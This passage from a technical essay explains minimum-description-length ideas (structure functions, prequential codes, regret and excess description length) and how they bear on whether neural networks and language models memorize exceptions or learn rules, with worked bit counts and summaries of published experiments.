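The second case is a table of pseudo-random digits. Suppose a 500-bit program expands a 128-bit seed into 10,000 bits that pass every practical test of randomness. As the limit rises to 500 bits, the curve falls only from 10,000 to about 9,500, and then it drops to 128. The minimal sufficient statistic is the generator, the seed is noise, and the whole table has a complexity of about 628 bits. A network that has not found the generator would have to store the table as thousands of separate exceptions, and anyone examining it would conclude that it had memorized noise. The structure function gives a different result because it places no limit on computing time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) raises this as a general problem, since unlimited computation makes many complex objects look simple, and it introduces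 epiplexity, a version of the idea for observers with limited computation. Even if such a generator existed for the 16 exceptions in the example, it would not help, because its 500 bits exceed the 116 bits of the list.

The third case is an exception that is noise in a small corpus and structure in a larger one. Suppose again that the 16 exceptions are all the inputs that begin with the same six bits, so that a second rule of about 10 bits covers them. One string in 64 begins this way, so the first 64 inputs would contain about one exception. Naming it takes 6 bits and the second rule takes 10, so the message is shorter if it lists the exception as an isolated error. For all 1,024 inputs, listing the exceptions takes 116 bits and the second rule still takes 10, so the same exception is now better described as an instance of a rule. Even the main rule saves only 2 bits on the first 64 inputs.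 The rule, the count of exceptions and the position of the one exception take 50 + 6 + 6 = 62 bits, compared with 64 for sending the labels directly.

Unlike the Canberra case, this one doesn't depend on whether the model may refer back to earlier data. It also agrees with Vereshchagin and Vitányi's observation that the curve for a sample drops to the sufficiency line early if the sample is large relative to the complexity of the process that generated it. Whether an exception counts as noise therefore depends on the data set, and can change as more data arrive.

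### Language models and progressively rarer facts

Pan and colleagues apply this picture to language models by treating training as the construction of a two-part code. The model part describes the network's architecture and parameters, and the data part is the training text encoded with the network's predictions. The structure function then gives the lowest training loss that any model of a given size could reach. They expect that as the size limit grows, the best model captures regularities in order of how many bits they save. A small model captures syntax, because every sentence uses it, and larger ones add common facts, then rarer facts. Beyond the minimal sufficient statistic, a model can lower its training loss only by memorizing random variation, such as which of several phrasings a writer happened to choose.

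A string of three segments illustrates the expected shape of the structure function. The first segment alternates 0 and 1, the second has a 1 at every prime-numbered position, and the third is random. The curve drops once when a short program captures the alternation, and again when the limit on model complexity allows a program that generates primes. After that, the curve follows the sufficiency line while the model stores the random segment almost bit by bit. If a corpus contains many facts whose frequencies fall off gradually, the separate drops merge into a smooth decline.

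To derive the decline, they assume a particular way of generating text, the Syntax-Knowledge model. Each sentence combines a piece of knowledge with a way of expressing it. For example, the knowledge might be that Alice was born on January 1, 2000, and the syntax part chooses between "was born on" and "entered the world on". The syntax part has a fixed number of parameters. The knowledge part has no such limit and follows a Pitman–Yor process, a random process in which new clusters of knowledge keep appearing but popular ones attract most of the additions. If n − 1 sentences already exist and belong to K clusters, with N_k sentences in cluster k, the next sentence

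- joins cluster k with probability (N_k − α)/(n − 1 + β),
- starts a new cluster with probability (β + αK)/(n − 1 + β).

Here α, between 0 and 1, controls how readily new clusters appear even after a lot of text, and β matters mostly at the start. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, after 100 sentences in 10 clusters, the next sentence starts a new cluster with probability 5% and joins a cluster of 40 sentences with probability 39.5%. In the long run, the i-th most common cluster's share of the text is proportional to i^(−1/α), a power law with a long tail of rare clusters.

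Pan and colleagues then bound the redundancy, the expected number of extra bits a code needs compared with a code based on the true source. (The regret instead compares a code with the final trained model.) For N sentences, the best achievable redundancy per sentence, averaged over the sources that the process can generate, is at most of the order

C_knw / N^(1−α) + C_syn / N,

leaving out logarithmic factors. C_syn depends on the number of syntax patterns and the parameters in each, and C_knw on the number of parameters that describe a cluster of knowledge. The syntax term falls quickly because there is a fixed amount to learn and more sentences to spread it over. The knowledge term falls more slowly because new clusters keep arriving. With α = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in data divides the syntax term by 100 and the knowledge term by only 10.

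Multiplying by N gives the total for the whole corpus. The syntax total stays constant, again apart from logarithms, while the knowledge total grows as N^α, which is a factor of 10 in the same example. This is the third hard case on a large scale, since more facts recur as the corpus grows and the amount of information worth storing has no upper limit. The theorem gives only an upper bound on redundancy, but Pan and colleagues also prove that redundancy cannot fall faster than N^(α−1) under a simpler model in which knowledge consists of questions and answers.

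A second theorem gives the model a capacity of C bits and assumes it has full knowledge of the source, so the only problem is how to divide the capacity among the clusters. The best allocation gives bits to the frequent clusters, where they reduce the average loss most. Clusters below a certain frequency get none, and the number that get some grows in proportion to C. The remaining redundancy shrinks as C^(1−1/α), so with α = 0.5 doubling the capacity halves it. The cutoff depends on how frequent a fact is relative to other facts. A fact may therefore appear hundreds of times in training and still get no bits, because they would reduce the average loss more elsewhere.

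### What the experiments found

Pan and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic biographies of 400,000 people. Each biography had six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer, and each attribute could appear in 50 sentence templates. Some people appeared much more often than others, following a power law. They trained models of different sizes on these texts, divided the facts into four classes by frequency, and measured the loss on the words that state the facts. Small models reduced the loss only for the most frequent class. As model size increased, the loss fell for the less frequent classes too, in the order the theory predicts. During training, the loss first fell for all classes, which they interpret as the models learning syntax, and later fell fastest for the frequent facts.

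A model of size 7.2 million consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, and more passes through the data did not help. In a two-part code, storing a fact shortens the total description once the fact has appeared about twice. The model's cutoff was much higher because it had run out of capacity, or because training used that capacity inefficiently. On the structure function, such a model is far to the left of the minimal sufficient statistic, where each bit added to the model part still removes many bits from the data part. A larger model that stores more of these facts has a longer model part, but the added bits describe recurring exceptions. The model part starts to include noise only beyond the minimal sufficient statistic.

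When every person appeared equally often, the loss no longer followed a power law. It stayed nearly flat until the models reached a critical size, then dropped sharply and levelled off. Since one person's biography is no simpler than another's, frequency determined the order in which the models learned facts in the power-law data. A preference for simple functions would not explain that order in these data, although Pan and colleagues compare it with simplicity bias.

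Pan and colleagues also trained models on FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web text, and tested them on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. Small models failed on facts that were rare in the training text, and larger models answered progressively rarer ones. The loss also fell as a power law with data and with model size. By comparing the fitted curves with the synthetic ones, they estimate that the frequency of facts in FineWeb-edu follows a power law with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5. Under their theorem, redundancy would then fall as C to a power between −0.35 and −0.5, so doubling the capacity would remove roughly 20% to 30% of it.

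The web-text results are weaker evidence for the theory than the synthetic ones. Other theories also predict power laws in the loss, and the PopQA test used the answer's popularity as a stand-in for how often a fact appeared in the training text. The number of parameters is also only a rough stand-in for the limit *a* in the structure function.

### Objections

The most basic objection is that no algorithm computes the curve. One can run all programs in parallel and keep the smallest set found so far. This estimate eventually reaches h(a), but nobody can know when it has. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no algorithm can find the minimal sufficient statistic to any reasonable precision, even given K(x). *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) adds the practical difficulty that even a rough estimate of sophistication requires a search over possible models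 and, for each one, a search over ways to specify the data given that model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* notes that highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a fixed limit. Pan and colleagues use the structure function only to motivate their data model and do not try to compute it.

Additive terms are a more serious problem for small data sets. Most of the results hold only up to some multiple of log₂ n, where n is the length of the data. For example, Vereshchagin and Vitányi analyze a search that replaces its current hypothesis whenever it finds a shorter two-part code. Their proof guarantees a better fit only if the new code is at least 8 log₂ n bits shorter, and even then only up to an unspecified constant. For the 1,024 labels in our example, 8 log₂ n is 80 bits, or the length of about 11 stored exceptions. The theorems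 therefore can't be used to decide whether 16 exceptions are structure or noise. The clear answer in the example comes from its stipulated code lengths.

The minimal sufficient statistic also depends on the tolerance, meaning how far above the minimum total length a message may be. The version with an error rate has a model part of 60 bits and a total of 179, while the version with the list has 176 bits, all in the model part. If these are the only two candidates, the minimal sufficient statistic has 60 bits when the tolerance is 5 bits and 176 when it is 2. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that sophistication is unstable in this sense, and that for prefix codes even a constant change in the tolerance can matter. A variant called coarse sophistication adds the tolerance to the score as a penalty. It would score the error-rate version at about 63 and the list version at 176,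 so a small change in tolerance could no longer reverse the choice.

Sophistication can also grow when the source has not become more complex. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) objects that it increases without limit, as the logarithm of the amount of data, even in rather simple situations. For example, encoding an error rate takes about ½ log₂ n bits, which rises from 5 bits for 1,024 labels to 10 for a million, although the rule and the process that produces the errors stay the same. Some of the model part's growth with more data therefore comes from greater precision rather than new structure. The N^α growth in Pan and colleagues' model is much faster and does come from new facts.

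That growth depends on the data model they chose. The Pitman–Yor process produces power-law frequencies by construction, and the synthetic texts had them too. The theorem on model size also assumes that the clusters are independent once the model is given. Under this assumption, a model can save bits on ostriches and emus only by storing each of them, because no rule about flightless birds can cover both. They leave reasoning and other kinds of knowledge for later work.

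## Prequential codes: paying for an exception when it first appears

A two-part code has to describe the model, which is hard for a neural network because the available codes for its weights give only upper limits on the model's description length. In a prequential code, the sender transmits the labels in order and encodes each one with the predictions of a network trained only on the labels already sent. The receiver trains an identical network on the labels decoded so far and uses it to decode the next one, so the sender never transmits the weights.

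The prequential approach goes back to Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. "Prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential", according to the abstract of the NeurIPS tutorial *Prequential Analysis*. The approach judges a forecaster by comparing each forecast with the outcome that follows, so no observation contributes to its own forecast.

### The code step by step

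Suppose the sender and receiver both have the inputs in the same order, only the sender has the labels, and there are K classes. Blier and Ollivier's version works as follows.

1. The sender encodes the first t₁ labels with equal probability for every class, so each takes log₂ K bits.
2. The sender and the receiver each train the same network on those t₁ labelled inputs.
3. The sender encodes labels t₁ + 1 to t₂ with the network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes them with its own copy of the network.
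4. Both parties train on all t₂ labelled inputs, use the result for the next block, and continue to the end of the list.

If there are n labels, the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and θ_s stands for the weights after training on the first t_s cases, the total length is

t₁ log₂ K + Σ_{s=1}^{S−1} Σ_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} −log₂ p_{θ_s}(y_i | x_i).

Each probability depends only on labels the receiver already has. The product of these probabilities is a probability for the whole sequence, so a prefix code of this length exists.

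With blocks of one label each, the parties would have to retrain after every label, which is too slow for a large network. Blier and Ollivier instead double the amount of training data from one block to the next. For MNIST, they encode the first 8 labels with equal probabilities, then train networks on 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 32,768 images. The last network encodes the remaining 27,232 labels. Marty and colleagues also use blocks of exponentially growing size, because the loss usually falls in rough proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The drawback is that the labels at the end of a block are predicted by a network that has seen only about half of the earlier cases.

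The sender's and receiver's copies of the network must match exactly. Yang and colleagues list what the parties share beforehand: the architecture, the initial weights, the optimizer with its settings, and the unlabelled inputs. Blier and Ollivier add a random seed, so both copies drop the same units and alter the images in the same way during training. They also require an explicit rule for stopping training that the receiver can apply without the labels it has not yet received. If the sender chooses a setting after looking at the labels, the message must include that choice, but identifying the best of 250 settings takes only 8 bits. In practice, researchers calculate the message length by adding up the losses, without building a receiver.

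### The 1,024 labels, one at a time

Suppose both parties start with a learner that already has the rule and expects one label in 64 to break it. The first pass then takes 118.9 bits, including 6 for each exception. This total is the same as the length of the data part of the two-part code with an error rate.

The total is 118.9 bits whether the learner stores each label or discards it after reading, because no input appears twice. The two-part code took 116 bits to put the list of exceptions into the model. The prequential code needs no extra bits for this, because it has already used 6 bits to send each exception, and the receiver can then store it without any further message.

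*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected length of a prequential code into two sums. The first is the entropy of the data, the number of bits that even a perfect predictor would need. The second is the divergence between the true probabilities and the learner's predictions, summed over the sequence. If each label breaks the rule independently with probability 1/64, the entropy is 0.116 bits per label, or 118.9 bits in total. The learner in the example has the correct probabilities, so its second sum is zero, and more memory could not lower the first.

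Suppose the same 1,024 labelled inputs arrive again. A learner that stored them can give each label a probability of 0.999, so encoding each label takes 0.0014 bits.

| Learner | First pass | Second pass | Two passes | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the rule | 118.9 | 118.9 | 237.8 | 1,189 |
| Stores every label | 118.9 | 1.5 | 120.4 | 132 |

As with the two-part code, storing exceptions becomes a disadvantage if enough of them were labelling errors and reappear with the correct label. Each corrected label takes 10 bits to encode for a learner that stored the wrong one. Storing gives a shorter second pass than the rule alone only when no more than 7 of the 16 exceptions reappear corrected.

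The saving also depends on whether the learner still has the stored labels when the inputs return. He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, define forgetting as the increase in the code length of earlier data after a model has trained on later data. If later training lowers the probability of a stored exception from 0.999 to 1/64, the learner forgets 6 bits, the same number it saved by storing the exception. He and Lin presented the MNIST digits one class at a time to networks that model the images themselves. Networks trained on all the classes seen so far forgot almost nothing, and a network trained only on the current class forgot the most.

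Ordinary training passes over the same data many times, but this is not recurrence in the sense of the table. Once the receiver has a label, both parties can train on it repeatedly without sending anything more. The code length includes only the loss on each batch before the network first trains on it, a detail that *From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls central to the scheme. Adding up the training losses over two passes gives the length of a code for two copies of the data set.

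### Finding a rule along the way

A learner that starts without the rule needs more than 118.9 bits. Suppose it considers two hypotheses, that the labels are coin tosses and that they follow the rule with an error rate of 1/64. It gives the second a prior probability of 2^(−50), to match the rule's 50-bit description, and predicts with the average of the two, weighted by how well each has predicted so far. It needs 168.9 bits in total, 50 more than a learner that starts with the rule.

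The extra bits come at the start. Each label adds 0.88 bits of evidence for the rule on average, so the learner needs about 57 labels to overcome the prior. Those labels take about 1 bit each, and later ones take 0.12 on average. An exception among the first few labels also takes only about 1 bit, because the learner doesn't yet expect the rule to hold. But it reduces the evidence for the rule by 5 bits, so the learner needs about five more ordinary labels, at 1 bit each, to recover. An exception therefore adds about 6 bits whether it comes early or late.

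The learner can also find a rule that covers the exceptions. Suppose again that the 16 exceptions all begin with the same six bits, and that after three of them the learner assigns probability 63/64 to each remaining one breaking the main rule too. The first three take 18 bits, the other 13 take 0.3 bits together, and the total for a learner that already has the main rule is 41 bits. A learner that stores each exception separately needs 118.9 bits. The code length on the first pass therefore differs between a learner that generalizes from its exceptions and one that only records them, but not between one that records them and one that discards them.

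In a network, a stored exception may also affect the predictions for similar inputs. If storing one mislabelled case made the network predict 50/50 on five similar inputs, their labels would take 1 bit each instead of 0.02. The prequential code includes these extra bits only if the similar inputs appear later in the sequence.

### The measurements on MNIST and CIFAR10

Blier and Ollivier compared prequential codes with the alternatives on MNIST and CIFAR10, which have ten classes each. The table shows how many thousands of bits are needed to send the labels to a receiver who has the images.

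| Code | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The two-part figures are lower limits because they count only the weights, not the remaining label errors. Published network compression methods reduced them to about 400 thousand bits for MNIST and 14 million for CIFAR10, which is still more than sending the labels with no model. The prequential code needed 0.07 bits per MNIST label and 0.9 bits per CIFAR10 label, compared with 3.32 for the uniform code. The networks used for the prequential code classified 99.5% of MNIST test images and 93.3% of CIFAR10 test images correctly, compared with 98.2% and 66.5% for the variational networks.

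The gap between the last two rows surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training directly minimizes its own code length. Under classical assumptions, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes approach the same length, nH + (d/2) log₂ n, for n labels of conditional entropy H and a model with d parameters. For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 labels, the second term alone would be 7.8 million bits, so the formula can't describe these networks. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimizer may not find the best distribution over the weights, that the family of distributions may be too simple, or that even the exact Bayesian code may be longer than the prequential one. They tried several priors and got similar results, so they doubt the prior is the main cause.

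The result removes one argument that large networks must be complex. Judging by their parameter counts, these networks seemed unable to compress their labels at all, but with the prequential code they compress them by a factor of 49 on MNIST and almost 4 on CIFAR10. These figures don't measure how much the networks stored.

### Why random labels don't compress

If the labels are random, there is no rule and every label is an exception. Blier and Ollivier prove that almost no set of random labels has a short code. Their proof counts programs, so it covers every architecture and training method, including one chosen after seeing the labels, because the program has to contain that choice.

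With K classes and n labels there are Kⁿ possible sequences. At most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1 programs are shorter than N bits, and each prints at most one sequence for the given inputs. If N is δ bits less than n log₂ K, there are fewer than Kⁿ/2^δ such programs, so the chance that one of them prints a random sequence is less than 2^(−δ). Random labels on the MNIST images take 199,316 bits with no model, and the chance that any program saves 20 bits is less than one in a million.

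Networks can fit random labels perfectly, but this doesn't shorten the message, because the receiver can train on a label only after decoding it. Earlier random labels give no information about the next one, so the best available prediction gives each class a probability of 1/10. By the time the network has trained on all the labels and its training loss is close to zero, the message has already taken 199 thousand bits.

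A network that memorizes may do worse than that. Suppose it is as confident about new images as about the ones it has stored, giving one class a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. With random labels it is right one time in ten, so each label takes about 6 bits on average, and the 60,000 labels take about 360,000 bits. The extra bits come from the network's unjustified confidence about new images, since memorization by itself adds nothing to the code length in the first pass.

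Blier and Ollivier go further and write that networks that fit random labels have no information in their parameters and have learned nothing. Their measurement supports this for the variational network, which did not fit the labels. An ordinarily trained network that reproduces all 60,000 random labels must hold about 199 thousand bits about them, because anyone with the images and the network could recover the labels, but it holds nothing that helps predict the next label.

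### The catch-up problem and switching

A prequential code can use more bits than the uniform code on its early blocks, because a large network trained on a few dozen images may overfit them and make confident mistakes on the next block. Even after the network improves, its total code length stays above the uniform code's until it has made up for those extra bits. Blier and Ollivier call this the catch-up phenomenon, a term from earlier work on model selection. Their best CIFAR10 network needed fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its cumulative total did not fall below the uniform code's until about 5,000.

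The sender can avoid much of this by switching between models. For each block, the sender picks whichever model encodes it in the fewest bits and tells the receiver which one to use. With four models and 13 blocks, these instructions take only 26 bits if all choices are equally likely. Switching between the uniform code, a small network and two versions of a larger one reduced the CIFAR10 total from 45.3 to 34.6 thousand bits. Switching only between different amounts of training with one architecture gave 34.9 thousand. On MNIST the total hardly changed, from 4.10 to 4.05 thousand.

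The 10.7 thousand bits saved on CIFAR10 would be enough to send almost 1,800 exceptions at 6 bits each, but they came from using a large network too early, not from exceptions in the data. A long prequential code is therefore weak evidence that a network stored a lot.

Early losses can also help distinguish between models. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) reports an experiment in which each image superimposes three MNIST digits in red, green and blue, and the label always matches the red digit. The networks saw the red channel alone, red and green, or all three. After enough of the 100,000 training examples, they predicted almost equally well, and ordinary validation gave no clear reason to prefer one. The prequential code was about 430 bits shorter for the network that saw only red. Most of the difference arose in the first 2,000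 examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant digits.

### Order, duplicates and pretrained weights

The length of a prequential code depends on what the sender and receiver share, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats it as the information in a data set relative to a learning algorithm. The sender and receiver also share the order of the data, which can affect the length. The learner that weighs two hypotheses needs 168.9 bits for the 1,024 labels in any order, because Bayesian updating always gives them the same total probability. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this, so the code length may depend on how the data are shuffled.

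The order must also not depend on the labels. If the sender put all 16 exceptions last, a learner could follow the rule for 1,008 labels and reverse it for the other 16, and the labels would take almost no bits. But the order of the list would then carry the 116 bits needed to identify the exceptions. Bornschein and colleagues use a random shuffle fixed beforehand, which avoids this.

The order within an example also matters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports an experiment in which language models predicted chess games, either the moves and then the final board, or the board and then the moves. The second order was harder to predict, although both contain the same information. For a learner with limited computation, a case can be an exception in one order but be predictable from the rest in the other.

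Duplicates in the data have the same effect as a second pass. If 64 of the 1,024 inputs, one of them an exception, appeared a second time, the copies would take 7.4 bits for a learner that keeps only the rule and 0.1 bits for one that stored them. This saving is real for someone who wants to send the data, but misleading for someone who wants to know how well a network handles new cases, because the copies aren't new cases.

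Pretraining can hide the bits that exceptions require. Suppose the shared starting network was already trained on data that included the 1,024 labels, and it stored them. The first pass then takes about 1.5 bits, and the 16 exceptions seem to need almost none. Storing them in the weights took bits, but the message omits those bits because both parties already have the network. Counting the weights as part of the message would include them. This is a practical concern, since Bornschein and colleagues recall that GPT-3's developers discovered some overlap between their training text and test sets only after training.

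### Larger data sets

Bornschein and colleagues also looked for shorter prequential codes on larger datasets. Their main method trains one network continuously. Each new batch first counts toward the code length, and then the network trains on it and on stored copies of earlier data. Training on earlier data again adds no bits, because the receiver has it too. They also adjust the network's confidence after each batch, which reduces the penalty for early overconfidence. The table gives lengths in thousands of bits, converted from natural logarithms.

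| Data set | Uniform code | Earlier prequential result | Bornschein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 166 | 45.3 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR100 | 332 | none given | 125.5 |
| ImageNet | about 12,800 | 4,790 | 2,780 |

The CIFAR10 improvement is smaller than it looks, because Blier and Ollivier had already reached 34.6 thousand bits with switching. The ImageNet result is more important. The dataset has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and its labels took a little over a fifth of their length under a uniform code.

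Continuous training gave the shortest codes for most computing budgets, but retraining from scratch for each block did better on CIFAR100 with a very large budget. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that a network that has already fitted part of the data learns less well from the rest, an effect other researchers had observed.

They also found little sign that larger networks do worse early in the sequence. In the same kind of random search over settings, networks of 34, 50 and 101 layers from one family needed 3.39, 3.19 and 2.84 million bits to encode the ImageNet labels, and the deepest was ahead from the beginning. On CIFAR100, narrowing a network made it do worse throughout the sequence. But the 50-layer network needed only 2.78 million bits on ImageNet after manual tuning, so tuning mattered at least as much as depth.

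The best ImageNet run made about 431,000 wrong predictions, roughly a third of the images. Even if these errors accounted for the whole code length, they would take 6.5 bits each, close to the 6 bits of an exception in the example. Some of the errors are on lasting exceptions, such as wrong labels, and others are on images that the network would have classified correctly later in training. By the end of the sequence, its error rate on test images was 26%. The code length doesn't separate the two kinds of error or show which images the network went on to store.

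*From Entropy to Epiplexity* tested language models on data that only look random. The researchers took random rows of 64 cells, updated each row 48 times by a fixed rule, and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row, using 100 million tokens in all (a token is a short piece of text or data that a model processes as one unit). With an update rule known as rule 30, the loss did not improve. The counting proof doesn't apply to these data, because a very short program computes every answer. But a prequential code built on these models would still treat every answer as an exception, because its length depends on the patterns the learner can find, even when a shorter description exists.

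Much of the unpredictability in ordinary text is inherent, because a writer could have chosen other words. Qiu and colleagues point out that the entropy part of a prequential code therefore keeps growing at a steady rate even after the model has stopped learning. Their alternative code describes only the trained model and is often orders of magnitude shorter. In those cases, most of the prequential code's length specifies the exact training data, which the code has to do whether or not the network stored any of it.

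## How much of a prequential code belongs to the model

A receiver who decodes a prequential code ends up with both the labels and the trained network, although nobody sent any weights. Blier and Ollivier argued that the code must therefore contain a description of the network, but they did not say how long that description is. The usual estimate is the prequential code length minus the bits that the final network needs to encode the data. "The data" can mean the training labels or new labels from the same source, and this choice decides whether stored exceptions count as part of the model.

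### Two subtractions on the 1,024 labels

Suppose again that each label breaks the rule independently with probability 1/64. A learner that already has the rule needs 118.9 bits for the first pass. If it then stores every label and gives each a probability of 0.999, the final network can encode the same labels in 1.5 bits. The regret is the difference, 117.4 bits. It would be 118.9 bits if the network gave every stored label probability 1. A learner that keeps only the rule needs 118.9 bits both times, so its regret is zero.

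If the final network encodes 1,024 new inputs with new exceptions, the stored labels don't help, so both learners need about 118.9 bits and the difference is zero for both. The difference computed this way is called the excess description length.

The table also includes learners that start without the rule, which need 50 bits more. The last column applies when the new data are the old inputs with the same labels.

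| Learner | Prequential code | Regret | Excess, new exceptions | Excess, same exceptions return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the rule, keeps only the rule | 118.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the rule, stores every label | 118.9 | 117.4 | 0 | 117.4 |
| Finds the rule, keeps only the rule | 168.9 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Finds the rule, stores every label | 168.9 | 167.4 | 50 | 167.4 |

For n labels, the regret exceeds the excess description length by n times the generalization gap, which is the final network's loss on new data minus its loss on the training data. In the second row, the gap is about 0.115 bits per label, which over 1,024 labels accounts for all 117.4 bits.

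### What the regret describes

Yang and colleagues prove that the regret is, on average and under one condition, at least as large as a description length of the trained weights. Write X for the training inputs, Y for their labels, θ for the trained weights, and Q_θ(Y|X) for the probability that the trained network gives to the labels. Let P be the true source of the labels. If one draws labels from P, trains the network on them and records the weights, the result is a joint distribution T over labels and weights. The condition is

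Q_θ(Y|X) ≥ T(Y|X, θ),

and the theorem then gives

E[L_preq − L̂] ≥ H_T(θ|X) − H_T(θ|X, Y) + E[KL(P ‖ Q_preq)].

L_preq is the prequential code length, L̂ is the code length of the training labels under the final network, and Q_preq is the probability that the whole sequence of networks assigns to the labels. H_T(θ|X) is the number of bits needed to send the weights to a receiver who knows the inputs, the training procedure and the source, but not the labels. H_T(θ|X, Y) is the part of this that comes from random choices during training, such as the order of the batches. The sender recovers those bits by the bits-back argument, and they are zero if training is deterministic. The difference between the two entropies is the information that the weights contain about the labels. The last term is the extra bits the code needs because the early networks predicted less well than the true source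 would.

The proof starts from the regret, which equals log₂ of Q_θ(Y|X)/Q_preq(Y|X). The condition lets us replace Q_θ(Y|X) with the smaller T(Y|X, θ). Bayes' rule then splits the logarithm into the net description length of the weights and log₂ of P/Q_preq, whose average is the divergence.

The learner that finds the rule and stores every label has 118.9 bits about the labels in its weights, and the 50 bits used to find the rule are the divergence. The learner that finds the rule and stores no labels has the same divergence, but its weights hold almost no information about which labels were exceptions.

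So the description length of the weights includes the exceptions but not the rule, because the code for the weights comes from T, which assumes knowledge of the true source. Every run on labels from that source ends with the same rule, so a receiver who knows T needs no bits to learn it. If the labels were a fixed function of the inputs and training were deterministic, the description length of the weights would be zero, however complicated the function. The term Yang and colleagues call the description length of the trained parameters measures what the weights retain about the chance details of one sample, which is not what most people mean by the complexity of a model.

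A mislabelled image is an accident of the particular sample, so its bits go into the weights term. The bits for the capital of Australia go into the divergence, because the source fixes that fact. The regret includes both terms. If the 16 exceptions were the same in every sample from the source, all 168.9 bits would move into the divergence, and the regret would still be 167.4 bits.

Regret also includes bits that don't correspond to anything in the final network, such as the 10.7 thousand that poor early predictions added to Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR10 code before they introduced switching.

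### Where the condition fails

Yang and colleagues explain that the condition holds when many label sequences lead to the same weights, so knowing the weights still leaves the labels uncertain. It fails if the network underfits, because Q_θ(Y|X) is then small. It also fails under strong memorization, because T(Y|X, θ) is then close to 1. They can't check the condition directly because nobody can compute T for a real network.

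The theorem's inequality fails for the storing learner. The learner's weights determine the labels, so T(Y|X, θ) is 1, while 1,024 predictions of probability 0.999 multiply to about 0.36. The right-hand side is 168.9 bits, which is 1.5 bits more than the regret of 167.4 bits.

The average prequential code length is the entropy of the labels plus the divergence, so the inequality holds exactly when the expected final training loss, in total bits, is no more than the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the weights are known. When the inequality fails, it fails by at most that training loss, which is small for a network that fits its labels almost perfectly.

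In deterministic training with 32-bit numbers, changing a single label will normally change at least the last digits of some weight. The weights then identify the labels in principle, even if the network can't reproduce them. If the learner that keeps only the rule were such a network, its weights would have a description length of 118.9 bits under T, and the theorem would require a regret of 168.9 bits, but the actual regret is 50. The assumption that many label sequences lead to exactly the same weights is therefore strong, and the theorem is most useful close to zero training loss.

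### The correlation with the generalization gap

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction that networks with a larger regret have a larger generalization gap. They trained 540 networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay and random seed, and kept those that classified more than 85% of their training images correctly. The Pearson correlation between the regret and the gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. The best competing measure, which combines information in a network's weights with information in its internal representations, reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error. An estimate of the information in the weights alone reached 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error.

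Correlations were similarly strong across 99 networks of 18 to 152 layers trained on CIFAR-100. Three small networks with very heavy weight decay had negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length. These three classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly, so they were far from the conditions the theorem covers.

These correlations are useful for predicting the gap without setting aside a test set. They are weaker evidence that the regret measures the complexity of the weights, because the regret and the gap overlap by definition. The regret per label is the average prequential loss minus the training loss, and the gap is the test loss minus the training loss, so they differ only by the excess description length per label. The prequential loss is also an average of losses on images the network had not yet trained on. With the 40 blocks that Yang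 and colleagues used, a network trained on the other seven-eighths of the images encoded roughly the last eighth of the labels, and its loss there is close to a test loss. One would expect a high correlation even if the weights' description length did not contribute to it.

### Subtracting the loss on new data

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* addresses a question about fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model on a particular task. Its aim is to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that the model already had or teaches it a new one. Only what carries over to new cases matters for that question, so it defines the excess description length as

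L_preq − n · L_test(θ*),

where n is the number of training labels and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new data. An earlier measure, surplus description length, subtracts n times the best loss that any model of the same kind could reach. That number is usually unknown, and test loss is easy to measure.

The paper proves that the expected excess is never negative if no training step raises the expected loss on the population the data come from. The network encodes each label before training on it, so its expected loss on that label is its expected loss on the population at that point. The expected excess is therefore the sum, over all the labels, of how much higher the expected population loss was when the network encoded the label than at the end of training. If no step raises that loss, every term is zero or more.

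A network that memorizes can violate this assumption, as the paper acknowledges. The paper argues that random labels give an expected excess of zero, because no training can reduce the loss on new random labels below log₂ K for K classes. But training can raise that loss. Suppose a network encodes the 60,000 random MNIST labels at 3.32 bits each, then memorizes them over many further passes and becomes so overconfident about new images that new random labels take about 6 bits each. The excess is then about −160,000 bits, while the regret is close to +199,000 bits. The paper interprets a negative excess as a sign that training has damaged the model's predictions, so a negative excess can't measure the model's size.

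A stored exception adds to the excess only to the extent that it recurs in new data. If half the new cases came from the old list with their old labels and half were new inputs, the storing learner that already has the rule would score about 59 bits, half of the 117.4 it scores when all the new cases come from the list. In general, according to the paper, learning something that saves Δ bits per case on a share π of the new data contributes about π · Δ bits per case. A fact like the capital of Australia adds to the excess if new text mentions it, while an obscure fact adds very little even if the network stored it perfectly.

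The excess also counts only what fine-tuning adds to the starting model. The paper previews experiments in which first training a model on multiplication in operator notation cut the information needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. An exception the starting model had already stored would seem to add no bits to the excess. Yang and colleagues object that the excess depends on a test set and so doesn't measure complexity from the training side alone.

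### Epiplexity

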